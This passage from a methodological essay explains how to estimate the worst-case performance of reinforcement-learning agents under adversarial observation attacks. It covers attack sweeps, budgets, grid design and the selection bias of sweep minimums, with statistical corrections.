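so the true mean return under a tested attack is an upper bound on the agent's worst-case performance. This makes the evidence from a sweep lopsided. If one permitted attack cuts the return from 90 to 20, the worst case is 20 or lower, even if forty other attacks had no effect. If the lowest of all forty-one means is 85, the worst case could be anything up to 85.

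The bound can be very loose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, ran six attacks on the same agents with the same limit on perturbation size. One of the agents had learned HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, through PPO, a standard training method. Its mean returns over 50 episodes were:

| Attack | How it works | Mean return |
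|---|---|---|
| None | | 7,117 |
| Critic attack | Follows the gradient of a network that estimates returns | 5,761 |
| Random noise | Adds noise within the limit | 5,486 |
| MAD | Changes the agent's action as much as possible | 1,836 |
| Snooping | Runs MAD on an imitation of the agent and reuses the perturbations | 1,637 |
| Robust Sarsa | Trains its own network to estimate the return each action leads to, and steers the agent towards bad actions | 489 |
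| Learned adversary | Trains a second agent to choose the perturbations | −660 |

An evaluator who had tried only the critic attack and random noise would have reported a return of 5,486, or 77% of normal, even though the agent ran backwards under the learned adversary.

The learned adversary, which later papers call SA-RL, comes closest to a direct search for $m^*(b)$. Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst perturbations is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and Zhang and colleagues train an attacker to solve it. The attacker's environment is the agent and the task together, its action at each step is a perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. An exact solution would achieve the worst case, but on tasks of this size the attacker is a neural network, and its training may stop well short of the best solution. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation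 marks for this reason.

In Zhang and colleagues' own results, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned adversary in 5 of 28 combinations of agent and task (own count). Four of the five differences are smaller than two standard errors. In the fifth, on a walking task, the agent scored 3,239 under Robust Sarsa and 3,663 under the learned adversary, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors (own calculation). Four of the five agents had trained against a learned adversary of the same kind, which may have made them better at resisting it than at resisting Robust Sarsa. Zhang and colleagues write that "the strongest adversary determines the true robustness of an agent". This is true of the strongest adversary the threat model permits, but the strongest one in a sweep gives only an upper bound on robustness.

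A certified lower bound approaches the worst case from below, with a proof that no permitted attack can push the return under a certain value. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to get it. For each observation, convex relaxation gives a range that contains every action a permitted perturbation could cause. Assuming the attacker can always force the worst action in that range gives a return at or below the true worst case. But the range can include actions that no permitted perturbation causes, and this pessimism builds up over an episode, so the bound may be too low to be useful. Liang and colleagues also train a network to estimate the bound, but that estimate carries no guarantee. A valid bound limits the search gap. With a certified bound of 30 and a true sweep minimum of 58, the gap is at most 28 points.

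Programming errors can also widen the search gap. Andam and colleagues found one in the published code of SA-Reg, in a routine that looks for the perturbation that changes the agent's behaviour most. The routine starts from the unperturbed observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. The code multiplied the noise by the small step size one time too many, so the noise had almost no effect, and later projects copied the error with the code. An evaluator could sweep the settings of a routine with this error and learn little about the agent.

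### Fixing the budget

The upper bound holds only for attacks within the budget, so the evaluator has to fix the budget before choosing any settings. Timed attacks need a cap on strikes, because otherwise the settings in a threshold sweep don't all use the same budget.

Suppose the threat model allows 100 strikes per episode and a sweep without a cap gives these results (invented numbers):

| Threshold | Mean strikes per episode | Mean return |
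|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 310 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 180 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 70 |

The lowest return is 22, but the attacker used about three times its budget to reach it. Excluding the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 leaves 47 as the minimum. Even that figure is doubtful, because an average of 95 strikes probably includes many episodes with more than 100. If the agent earns reward for surviving, dropping those episodes would make the attack look stronger than it is, because the longest episodes have both the most strikes and the highest returns.

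It is better to cap the attack itself at 100 strikes and rerun all four thresholds, so that every setting stays within the budget. A threshold of 0.4 might do more damage with 100 strikes than 0.6 does, and an evaluator who excluded 0.4 would never find out. If the threat model instead limits the average number of strikes, the uncapped result for 0.6 is still valid.

The attacker's capabilities also include how much it can practise against the agent. SA-RL needs no access to the agent's internals, but Andam and colleagues let each SA-RL attacker train for 2 million steps against the agent it would later attack. An attacker who can't get a copy of the agent, or can't interact with it for that long, couldn't do this. The evaluator should state in the threat model how much practice the attacker is allowed, before seeing which attacks do the most damage.

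### Choosing the range and spacing

Thresholds at equal intervals can be a poor choice. Suppose 90% of an agent's attack scores lie below 0.1. With ten thresholds spaced evenly from 0.1 to 1.0, the attack would never strike at more than 10% of the steps, and the evaluator would learn nothing about more frequent attacks. The evaluator can instead record the scores in some unattacked episodes and pick the thresholds that 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of those scores exceed. Since strikes shift the scores, the evaluator should also record how often the attack struck at each threshold.

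How close together the thresholds need to be depends on how sharply the return changes. If the return varies smoothly near the most damaging threshold $t_0$, then

$$J(t) \approx J(t_0) + \frac{c}{2}(t-t_0)^2,$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the curve bends. With a spacing of $h$, some tested threshold lies within $h/2$ of $t_0$, so the sweep misses the lowest point by at most about $ch^2/8$. Suppose the return rises by 8 points when the threshold is 0.1 away from $t_0$. A spacing of 0.2 can then miss by up to 8 points and a spacing of 0.1 by up to 2 (own calculation). Halving the spacing cuts the largest possible miss to a quarter. The formula fails if the curve has a narrow dip between two tested thresholds. A second pass at the midpoints is the simplest way to look for one.

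Learning rates and step sizes usually need spacing by a constant ratio, because useful values can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured how attacks on image classifiers perform with the wrong settings. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack lost almost half its performance when its learning rate was off by a factor of ten, and it stopped working with larger errors. Brendel and colleagues' own attack lost less than 15% when its main setting was off by a factor of a hundred. A grid with one value per factor of ten would therefore be enough for their attack but could miss most of what C&W can do.

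### Tuning against each defence

Researchers now train many more attackers against each agent than they used to. Zhang and colleagues ran the Robust Sarsa attack with 30 settings from earlier work. For the learned adversary, they trained between 100 and 200 attackers per agent, varying the learning rates and some other training settings. In both cases, they reported the strongest attack.

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues reported tests with 2,328 attackers per agent. They used Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and a newer attack, PA-AD, which trains a second agent to choose a bad action and then computes the perturbation that pushes the victim towards it. The computing times come from a companion paper that used the same numbers of attackers, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*:

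| Attack | Settings in the grid | Attackers trained | CPU-hours per method and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Andam and colleagues say that they trained PA-AD three times at each setting, and the sizes of the other two grids imply the same. The sweep therefore covers 776 different settings, still far more than the 30, 50 or 216 adversaries they count in earlier work.

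The evaluator also needs to tune the attacks against each defence separately. To test whether the same strong settings would work against every defence, Andam and colleagues trained six defences and ran the same 432 PA-AD configurations against each. For each defence, they picked the 5% of configurations (about 22) that gave the lowest returns. They compared these lists for each pair of defences using the Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 22 had 11 in common, the similarity would be 11/33, or about 0.33. Two lists drawn at random from the 432 would have only about one in common, for a similarity of about 0.03 (own calculations).

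Andam and colleagues conclude from the low similarities that the best configurations do not transfer between defences, so an agent can look robust only because the evaluator tuned the attack on a different defence.

I find the conclusion plausible, but low overlap could have other causes. If fifty configurations do nearly the same damage, small differences decide which 22 make the list. Luck in training can also change the list, because the same configuration can produce a strong attacker on one run and a weak one on the next. Comparing the lists from two training runs against the same defence would show how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed. The Jaccard similarity also doesn't show by how many points a borrowed setting overstates a defence's worst-case score. To measure that, the evaluator can run defence A's most damaging setting against defence B and subtract the minimum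 in B's own sweep from the result. A difference of 5 points would hardly matter, but 500 could change which defence looks better.

When Brendel and colleagues used one C&W setting for all their image classifiers, rather than choosing one for each, the attack's performance fell by a further 16%, while the performance of their own attack did not fall.

### Training each attacker several times

A learned attacker's strength depends on the random seed of its training run as well as on its settings. Suppose a learning rate produces a strong attacker in a third of training runs, on average, and a weak one in the rest. An evaluator who trains once will miss the strong attacker 67% of the time. The chance of missing it falls to 30% with three runs and 13% with five (own calculation).

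Taking the lowest mean over training runs is legitimate even for a committed attacker, because the attacker can train several times in advance, see which result does the most damage, and use that one from then on. This requires no hindsight, unlike taking a per-episode minimum.

The defence's training is random too, but the evaluator shouldn't simply pick the best run. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness, because results varied so much between runs. Treating attack and defence differently makes sense if the aim is to judge the training method, because someone who uses the method once should expect a typical agent, while an attacker can keep its best attempt.

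Brendel and colleagues compared the effects of extra settings and extra repetitions. As a baseline, they ran each attack with eight settings and five repetitions per setting, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Using one setting instead of eight reduced performance by only 4%, while using one setting and one repetition reduced it by 15% to 19%. Repetition therefore mattered more than the number of settings in that experiment. The results date from 2019 and concern attacks on classifiers, where an attacker can keep the best result for each image, so the percentages won't carry over to learned attackers on agents. But the results suggest that an evaluator with time for 40 runs shouldn't automatically use 40 different settings.

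### Checking the edges of the grid

If the most damaging setting lies at the end of the tested range, a more damaging one may lie beyond it. The evaluator should extend the grid in that direction until the return stops falling.

A study of robot control shows how much this can matter. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, tested policies that turn camera images into movements of a simulated robot arm. The attack puts a patterned patch in the scene, and its designers had published both a finished patch and the settings for producing one. Jiang kept the number of training passes fixed and changed only the step size. In one task the arm has to put a can in a bin, and over 200 episodes per cell the success rates were:

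| Step size | Undefended policy | Defended policy | Loss recovered by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (published) | 18.5% | 54.0% | 44.4% |
| 0.0005 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.0015 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |

The defence is extra training that makes the vision part of the policy less sensitive to the patch. The last column gives the share of the drop in success that the defence reverses. The defence appears to recover nearly half of that drop at the published step size, but it recovers about a tenth at five times that step size.

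This grid doesn't need to be extended, even though the lowest success rate in the table is at the largest step size tested. Between step sizes of 0.0005 and 0.005, the undefended policy's success rate fell by half a percentage point, or one episode in 200. The attack had already levelled off at 0.0005, so the published step size was five times too small. For a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, Jiang reports results at only the published step size and 0.005. The undefended success rate fell from 70% to 47.5%, but two points aren't enough to show whether it would have fallen further. All of these results come from simulation and concern one attack and one version of the defence.

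Noise can make it hard to tell whether an attack has levelled off. Jiang varied the number of optimisation steps in a second attack. The undefended success rate was 78% with 50 steps, 56% with 200 and 64% with 500, and Jiang treated 200 steps as the saturation point. The rise from 56% to 64% could be noise, since repeating one 50-episode test on the same seeds also changed its result by 8 points. An evaluator in this position should run more episodes at the last few settings before deciding where the attack levels off.

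Jiang then applied the 200-step attack to a different type of policy, where it reduced success to zero both with and without a second defence. To get a measurable difference, Jiang cut the attack to 20 steps, and success was then 59.5% with the defence and 1% without it. The 20-step result is useful for describing a weak attacker, but worst-case success at that budget is still zero with or without the defence. An evaluator who wants to compare the worst cases of two defences should keep the attack at full strength and lower the budget until the scores differ.

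Testing several budgets also checks the search. Every attack allowed under a small budget is allowed under a larger one, so $m^*(b)$ can't rise as $b$ grows. If the sweep minimum rises by more than noise can explain, the search at the larger budget missed a stronger attack. Rerunning the strongest attack from the smaller budget, with its perturbations unchanged, will usually remove the rise. In Andam and colleagues' results for one defence on HalfCheetah, the lowest return rose from 4,035.3 to 4,035.8 when the budget grew from 0.05 to 0.075, which is negligible when returns vary by around 500 points between episodes.

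### Plotting the minimum against the number of settings

The evaluator can also ask how much the minimum was still falling when the sweep ended. The order of the settings in a grid is arbitrary, so it is best to average over all orders. Sort the $K$ observed means from lowest to highest, $\hat J_{(1)} \le \dots \le \hat J_{(K)}$. The average minimum over all possible choices of $k$ settings is

$$\bar m(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{K-k+1} \hat J_{(i)}\,\binom{K-i}{k-1}\Big/\binom{K}{k}.$$

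The fraction is the probability that the $i$th lowest mean is the lowest among the $k$ chosen settings. This happens when setting $i$ is chosen and the other $k-1$ settings all come from the $K-i$ that rank above it.

Suppose the ten thresholds of the running example gave means of 54, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 70, 75 and 82. One threshold chosen at random would give 65.3 on average, the lowest of two would average 60.4, the lowest of five would average 56.6, and the lowest of all ten would be 54 (own calculation). Doubling the sweep from five thresholds to ten would therefore lower the minimum by 2.6 points on average.

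The drop over the last doubling is more informative than the shape of the curve. On this kind of plot, each extra setting lowers the curve by no more than the one before it, so the curve flattens whatever the results. The final step is the difference between the two lowest means divided by $K$, here $(58-54)/10 = 0.4$, so it would look small in almost any large sweep.

A small drop over the last doubling is evidence only about the kinds of attack already in the sweep. In the HalfCheetah example from Zhang and colleagues, an evaluator could have tuned the critic attack until its curve was flat and never come near −660. The plot should therefore mark where each type of attack enters. If a new type sharply lowers the minimum after the others have levelled off, the evaluator has reason to look for another. Noise also lowers the curve, because the minimum of many noisy averages keeps falling as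 the sweep adds settings, even when every setting is equally damaging.

### When a full sweep costs too much

The sweep by Andam and colleagues took about 1,382 CPU-hours for each method and task, or about 22 hours on a 64-core machine (own calculation). In their companion paper, they compared eight methods on three tasks, which took about 33,000 CPU-hours. That doesn't include training the agents or the extra tests they used to decide which agents to report. The agents were also small and ran on fast simulators. Many research groups could not afford the same sweep on an agent that plays video games from images, let alone on a physical robot.

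The objection is a good one against requiring thousands of attackers in every paper, but a small sweep is enough to show that a defence fails, because one damaging attack proves it. Researchers need a large sweep if they want to claim that a defence holds, and they can reduce the work involved in several ways.

Staged screening uses this asymmetry. Andam and colleagues trained many versions of each defence and first discarded those that performed poorly without an attack. They ran the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers, less than 1% of the full set, and gave the full sweep only to the versions that did well. In the companion paper, they screened with 40 Robust Sarsa attackers instead. If one version's mean return falls to 1,000 in the screening and another still has a minimum of 2,000 after the full sweep, dropping the first was right as long as the averages are accurate, because its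 worst case over the full sweep can't be above 1,000. Surviving the screening is very weak evidence of robustness, so a version's screening score shouldn't be reported as its robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also worked in stages. For each method, they ranked their 21 agents by robustness to the attacks that needed less compute, picked the median agent, and trained the learned adversaries only against that one. This avoided about 95% of the most compute-intensive work, but the agent they picked may not be the median against the learned adversaries.

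Random search is another way to reduce computation. It draws each setting at random from the chosen range instead of working through a grid. The 144 settings in the Robust Sarsa grid include only six different learning rates, whereas 144 random draws would include 144. That helps if the learning rate matters much more than the other parameters. If 5% of the possible settings are close to the most damaging, the chance of drawing at least one of them rises from the earlier 51% with 14 draws to 76% with 28 and 94% with 56 (own calculation).

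Andam and colleagues compared grid search with random search by running Robust Sarsa against agents trained with one defence, PA-ATLA. They tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings over the same range as the grid. None found a stronger attack than the grid, but the larger searches came closer to the grid's result. Andam and colleagues prefer the grid for final evaluations because it adds no randomness and others can repeat it exactly. An evaluator can also make a random search repeatable by publishing the list of settings. The comparison covers one attack on one defence, so it gives limited support for either method. It suggests that a random search of 56 settings is a sensible choice for someone who can't run 144, but that seven settings are too few.

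The evaluator can also set a computing limit and choose a small ensemble of attacks that does as much damage as possible within that limit. The subset that Scionis and colleagues chose for image classifiers worked well on new models, but a fixed ensemble of learned attackers may transfer less well. If the strongest PA-AD configurations differ from one defence to the next, an ensemble chosen on old defences may be weak against a new one.

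An ensemble that mixes types of attack may do better than one that mixes settings of a single type. PA-AD took 68% of the computing time in Andam and colleagues' sweeps, yet it gave the lowest return for only one of the 18 combinations of method and task in their main results (own count). Dropping PA-AD would have saved that time and changed only one of the 18 minimums, though nobody could have known that beforehand. To test whether a smaller ensemble is good enough, the evaluator can choose it using all the available defences except one, run it on that one, and compare its minimum with the minimum from a full sweep. The evaluator can repeat this with each defence left out in turn, and the largest gap between the two minimums is a reasonable warning to publish beside any result from the ensemble alone.

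## How noisy episodes bias the minimum, and how to correct it

Each setting added to a sweep may be a stronger attack, but it also adds another noisy average that could be the lowest by chance. Selection bias is the average amount by which the lowest measured average falls below the lowest true average.

### Why the lowest average is too low

Keep the budget fixed, and write $J_k$ for the true mean return at threshold $t_k$ and $\hat J_k$ for the average observed over $n$ episodes. Each observed average is unbiased, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat J_k] = J_k$. The sweep minimum $\hat m_K$ is not, and the proof takes two steps:

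1. In every experiment $\min_j \hat J_j \le \hat J_k$, whichever $k$ we pick. Taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat m_K] \le J_k$.
2. This holds for every $k$, including the threshold with the lowest true mean, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat m_K] \le m_K$.

The same result for maxima appears in the work of van Hasselt (2013), *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, along with the condition for the bias to be zero. Restated for minima, let $k^*$ be a threshold with the lowest true mean. Then

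$$m_K - \mathbb{E}[\hat m_K] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_{k^*} - \min_j \hat J_j\big].$$

The difference on the right is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero with probability one. The bias therefore disappears only when the truly strongest threshold always gives the lowest observed average. If two thresholds tie for strongest, both would have to give that lowest average every time, which practically never happens when their noise is independent.

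The proof requires only that the averages be unbiased, not that they be independent or that returns be normally distributed, so the same effect appears in many fields. In auctions it is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Van Hasselt credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the version in decision analysis, the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the best estimated value should expect to be disappointed by it. An evaluator running a sweep picks an option on the attacker's behalf, and should likewise expect the chosen attack to do less damage on a second run.

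### How large the bias is

Aven (1985) found a limit that holds for any true means and any noise with finite variance. As van Hasselt gives it, with the signs reversed for minima,

$$m_K - \mathbb{E}[\hat m_K] \le \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{Var}(\hat J_k)}.$$

If every average has the same standard error $s$, the right-hand side is $s\sqrt{K-1}$. In the running example, with ten thresholds and a standard error of 2.83, the bias can't exceed 8.5 points.

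The actual bias is usually well below this limit. Van Hasselt describes the limit as tight for independent averages with identical distributions, but this seems to be a mistake. The bias reaches the limit only if the errors of the $K$ averages cancel exactly in every experiment, with one average far too low and the others slightly too high, which doesn't happen when the errors are independent.

A normal approximation gives a more realistic figure. Averages over 50 or more episodes are often close to normally distributed. If all the true means are equal and the errors are independent, then

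$$\mathbb{E}[\hat m_K] = m_K + s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big],$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables. With the running example's standard deviation of 20 per episode, this gives (own calculations):

| Settings $K$ | Expected minimum of $K$ standard normals | Bias with 50 episodes each | Bias with 1,000 episodes each | Aven's limit with 50 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
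| 2 | −0.56 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| 20 | −1.87 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 12.3 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 28.1 |

Suppose every threshold in the running example does equal damage, with a true mean of 70. The evaluator will still report about 65.6 on average, or about 69.0 with 1,000 episodes per threshold.

We can check the formula against one of van Hasselt's simulations. He simulated 1,000 web advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50%, and showed each to 100 visitors. The highest observed rate exceeded the true rate by more than 15 percentage points. Each observed rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normals is about 3.24, so the formula predicts an overestimate of about 16 points (own calculation).

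The bias grows slowly with the number of settings. Going from 10 settings to 100 raises it by 63%, and running about 2.7 times as many episodes per setting would cancel the increase. But if the total number of episodes is fixed, adding settings also makes each average noisier, so a very fine grid with very few episodes per setting can make any agent look fragile. With 500 episodes in all, the bias is 2.3 points for five thresholds with 100 episodes each, and 22 points for 100 thresholds with five episodes each (own calculations).

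With enough episodes per attacker, the bias is tolerable even in a very large sweep. In the tests by Andam and colleagues, the returns of the Advis agent on the two-legged walking task had a standard deviation of 1,463 under its strongest attack. If all 2,328 attackers were equally damaging and equally noisy over their 1,000 episodes each, the bias would be about 160 points (own calculation, treating their interquartile means as ordinary averages). The agent's reported minimum was 2,155, and the next best agent's was 1,624, so a bias of this size would not account for the 531-point lead.

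Waltz and Okhrin (2022) point out in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* that this bias is especially large when the true means are equal. When one threshold is clearly strongest, it nearly always gives the lowest average, so noise has little effect on which threshold is selected. In the running example, if one threshold has a true mean of 60 and the other nine stay at 70, the bias falls from 4.4 points to less than 0.1 (own calculation). An evaluator therefore can't tell how large the bias is from the grid size alone. A sweep needs little correction if one average is far below the rest, but probably needs a lot if every average is within a few points of the lowest.

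The bias also depends on whether the evaluator averages over conditions before or after taking the minimum. Suppose the running example covers five conditions, with 50 episodes per threshold in each condition and a true mean of 70 for every threshold and condition. The pointwise minimum has a bias of 4.4 points in each condition, so the average of the five minimums has the same bias. For the committed attacker, the evaluator first averages each threshold over the five conditions, which reduces the standard error to 1.26 and the bias to 1.9. The two estimates then differ by about 2.4 points on average (own calculation). An evaluator could mistake this difference for the value of knowing the condition in advance, which is zero here because the true means are all equal.

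When higher scores are worse for the defender, the worst case is the maximum, and noise biases it upward. Suppose 17 jailbreaks all have a true success rate of 20%, and an evaluator tries each on its own random sample of 100 requests. The highest observed rate will be about 27% on average (own calculation).

### Giving every setting the same luck

An evaluator can reduce the bias without running more episodes by using the same set of environment seeds for every setting. Each episode number has its own seed, so episode 1 has the same starting position and environment randomness under all ten thresholds. An easy starting position then raises all ten averages together, which doesn't change their order.

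To see how much this helps, split the error of each average into a common part and a separate part:

$$\hat J_k = J_k + s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k\right).$$

Here $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ are independent standard normals, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two averages. The common part shifts all the averages, and therefore their minimum, by the same amount. Its mean is zero, so it adds no bias. If the true means are equal, the bias is therefore $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent averages. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias in the running example from 4.4 to 2.2 points and raises the expected sweep minimum to 67.8.

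The evaluator can't choose the correlation, though. Once a strike changes the agent's action, the game unfolds differently, and the same random numbers may no longer produce comparable events. Returns from long episodes with many strikes may therefore be only weakly correlated. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the bias by only about 11%. The evaluator can estimate the correlation by pairing episodes that share a seed and correlating their returns.

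Sharing seeds also makes the sweep minimum vary more. If the 50 seeds happen to be easy, all ten averages are too high, and so is the sweep minimum. In the running example, a correlation of 0.75 raises the standard deviation of the sweep minimum from 1.7 to 2.6 points. Sharing seeds is still worthwhile here, because the root mean square error, which combines bias and scatter, falls from 4.7 to 3.4 (own calculations).

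### Comparing two defences after unequal sweeps

This bias can distort the ranking of defences, because evaluators often test some defences more than others. Suppose defences A and B both have a true mean of 70 at every threshold, and an evaluator tests A at 5 thresholds and B at 100, with 50 episodes per threshold. The expected sweep minimums are 66.7 for A and 62.9 for B, a gap of nearly 4 points between two equally good defences. Unequal numbers of episodes have a similar effect. If the evaluator instead tests both at 10 thresholds, with 50 episodes per threshold for A and 1,000 for B, the expected minimums are 65.6 for A and 69.0 for B.

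Matching the sweeps doesn't fully solve the problem. If A's returns have a standard deviation of 10 and B's have one of 40, ten thresholds with 50 episodes each give biases of 2.2 and 8.7 points (own calculations). The bias also depends on how much a defence's performance varies across thresholds. There is almost no selection bias when one threshold is much worse than the rest, because that threshold gives the minimum every time. A defence that holds up equally well at every threshold has the full bias, so the sweep minimum understates its robustness more.

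In a real comparison, a larger sweep is also more likely to include a damaging attack, so part of B's lower score may reflect a real weakness. The evaluator can roughly separate the two effects using $\bar m(k)$, the average minimum over all choices of $k$ settings from a sweep. B's value at $k = 5$ is comparable with A's minimum over five settings, provided the two grids cover the same range in the same way. But this discards evidence about B from the other 95 settings. It is better to run the missing 95 settings against A and then measure the strongest attack on each defence again.

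### Testing the selected setting on fresh episodes

The usual correction keeps the choice of setting apart from the measurement of its damage:

1. Run the sweep and find the threshold $\hat k$ with the lowest average.
2. Run that threshold again on episodes that played no part in choosing it.
3. Average only the new episodes. This is the fresh-episode estimate, $\hat F$.

The new episodes don't know which threshold was lucky in the sweep, so their average is unbiased for whichever one the evaluator selected. Across repetitions of the whole experiment,

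$$\mathbb{E}[\hat F] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\hat k = k)\, J_k \ \ge\ m_K,$$

because a weighted average of true means can't be lower than the lowest of them. Equality holds only if the sweep always selects a threshold with the lowest true mean. Van Hasselt proves the corresponding result for cross-validation, which uses the same idea. Combining it with the earlier inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat m_K] \le m_K \le \mathbb{E}[\hat F].$$

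The sweep minimum is too low on average and the fresh-episode estimate is too high on average, so the two bracket the true minimum over the grid in expectation. For the running example with nine thresholds at a true mean of 70 and one that may be lower, the expected values are (own calculations, with normal errors):

| True mean of the strongest threshold | Chance of selecting it | Expected sweep minimum | Expected fresh-episode estimate |
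|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (all equal) | 10% | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| 68 | 25% | 65.3 | 69.5 |
| 65 | 60% | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| 60 | 96% | 59.9 | 60.4 |

When all ten thresholds are equal, it doesn't matter which one the evaluator picks, and the fresh-episode estimate is right on average. In the row for 65, the evaluator picks a weaker threshold 40% of the time, so the fresh-episode estimate is 2 points too high on average, while the sweep minimum is only 1 point too low. A fresh test therefore doesn't always reduce the size of the bias. Van Hasselt proved that in some problems every variant of cross-validation has a larger bias than the plain maximum. In one of his simulations, which fitted curves to noisy data, the plain maximum had a bias of 0.018, compared with −0.190 for a cross-validated estimate.

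The two errors have different consequences for a defender, however. The fresh-episode estimate measures the damage done by one specific attack that anyone can run again. The true mean return under that attack, as under any permitted attack, is an upper bound on the agent's worst-case performance, even if another threshold in the grid was stronger. The sweep minimum may be a return that no tested attack can produce. The fresh-episode estimate does not narrow the search gap.

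Van Hasselt recommends computing both kinds of estimate and treating close agreement as a sign that both are more likely to be accurate. He advises against averaging them, because the true value can lie near either one. If the sweep minimum is 54 and the fresh average is 55, the evaluator has little reason for concern. If the fresh average is 62, either the sweep average was low by chance or the new episodes were easy, and running more episodes at the leading thresholds would help show which.

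In a single experiment, the fresh average and the sweep minimum can come out in the wrong order. If all ten thresholds are equal and the fresh test has 50 episodes, the fresh average is the lower of the two in about 9% of experiments (own calculation). The bracket applies to averages over many experiments, so confidence limits need a separate calculation.

Fresh episodes must use new random seeds. Rerunning the selected threshold on the sweep's seeds may reproduce the same lucky episodes, and in a deterministic simulator it will reproduce them exactly. If an attack trains its own network, the evaluator should run the selected network on new episodes rather than train another with the same settings.

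### Splits, cross-validation and a second stage

An evaluator who has recorded 50 episodes for each threshold can use 25 to choose the threshold and the other 25 to measure robustness at that threshold. This needs no new runs, but the choice is less reliable and the final figure uses only half of the chosen threshold's episodes.

In two-fold cross-validation, the evaluator selects on the first half of the recordings and measures on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. According to Waltz and Okhrin, the average has the same expected value as the result of a single split, but lower variance. The variance doesn't necessarily fall by half, because the two results are correlated.

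With ten folds, the evaluator selects on 45 episodes per threshold, measures on the remaining five, and repeats this until each fold has been used for measuring. Selection is then nearly as reliable as with all 50 episodes, so the bias is smaller than with fewer folds, but each measurement is noisy. Van Hasselt also tested the reverse, selecting on one fold and measuring on all the others, which has a lower variance and a larger bias. The best choice depended heavily on the problem. In his simulations with 30 advertisements whose click rates ran evenly from 2% to 5%, the plain maximum was the most accurate method, but with 3,000 advertisements it was the least accurate. The standard five-fold and ten-fold versions, which many researchers use by default, were never the most accurate in his experiments.

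Another disadvantage of cross-validation for attack sweeps is that different folds may select different thresholds. The result is then an average over several attacks, so there is no single attack to rerun. Cross-validation is most useful for reanalysing saved returns when further runs are impossible.

If the evaluator can still run the agent, a split wastes effort, because half of the episodes at the nine rejected thresholds contribute nothing to either the choice or the final figure. A two-stage design spends them where they matter. The evaluator runs every threshold briefly, gives the leading ones more episodes, and then tests the winner on a fresh batch. The table compares three ways to spend 500 episodes on ten thresholds, when one has a true mean of 65 and the others have 70 (own calculations, the last selection chance being approximate):

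| Design | Chance of selecting the strongest | Standard error of the final average |
|---|---|---|
| One split: 25 episodes per threshold to select, 25 to measure | 42% | 4.0 |
| Sweep, then test: 40 per threshold, then 100 fresh ones for the lowest | 54% | 2.0 |
| Two stages, then test: 25 per threshold, 50 more for the three lowest, then 100 fresh ones for the winner | about 60% | 2.0 |

The last batch in the two-stage design is essential. Without it, an evaluator who reports the lowest of the three averages after the second stage is again selecting on noise, though among three thresholds instead of ten. The design can also drop the strongest threshold early, since in this example that threshold is among the three lowest after the first stage only about 73% of the time. Keeping five thresholds instead of three would make this less likely but leave fewer extra episodes for each.

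### Why no formula removes the bias everywhere

The right correction to the sweep minimum depends on the gaps between the true means, which the evaluator doesn't know. In the running example, adding back the expected bias of 4.4 points is right if all ten thresholds have the same true mean. But if one threshold has a true mean of 60 and the rest have 70, the sweep minimum already averages about 59.9, and adding 4.4 points would raise that to 64.3.

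A cleverer formula can't escape this. Van Hasselt cites proofs from 1968 and 1985 that no estimator is unbiased for all possible true means, first for two normal distributions and then for any number of settings and a wider family of distributions. Two thresholds are enough to show the reason. Their true minimum is

$$\min(J_1,J_2) = \frac{J_1+J_2}{2} - \frac{|J_1-J_2|}{2},$$

which has a sharp corner where $J_1 = J_2$. The expected value of an estimator, averaged over normal noise, changes smoothly as the true means change. A smooth function can't match one with a corner at every point, so any estimator has to be wrong for some pairs of means.

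Resampling the recorded episodes, a technique known as the bootstrap, gives an estimate of the bias that can be subtracted from the minimum. Van Hasselt notes that the corrected minimum is still biased and typically varies more than the original estimate.

Other methods compromise between using the plain extreme and using a split. One that Waltz and Okhrin describe weights each average by the estimated probability that it is the extreme one, and its bias lies between those of the other two. Their own method uses a statistical test to decide which averages to include. Adapted to minima, it drops every setting whose mean is significantly higher than the lowest, then averages the remaining means.

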